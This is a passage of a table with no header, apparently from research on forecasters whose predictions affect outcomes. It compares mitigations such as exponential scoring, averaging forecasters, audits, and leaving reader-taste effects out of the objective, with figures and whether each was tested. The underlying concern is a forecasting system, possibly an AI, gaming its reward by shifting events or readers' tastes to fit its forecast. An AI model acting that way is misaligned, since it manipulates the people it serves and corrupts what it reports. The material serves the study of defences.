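| Ignore the effects of forecasts in training | 30% | Any reward for those effects during training | Fixed data, and written criteria for choosing what to publish | No |
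| Report a range | 30% | The choice between fixed points | Knowledge of how people react to every range | No |
| Exponential scoring rule | 31.4%, with k at 30 | Most of the error, but not the preference between fixed points | Two outcomes, a limit on influence, enormous differences in penalties | No |
| Average ten forecasters | 29.1% | Most of each forecaster's influence | No coordination | No |
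| Fixed pay and audits | 30% | The stake in the outcome, and the reward for research | Audits that reveal the honest probability | No |
| Score the error alone | 30% | The gain from predictable events | At least two outcomes per forecast | No, only on synthetic data |
| Leave delicate effects out of the objective | 30%, if the default is no forecast | The gain from changing the delicate part | A model of how that part would have developed | Yes, on a simulated news site; readers' tastes changed less but still changed |
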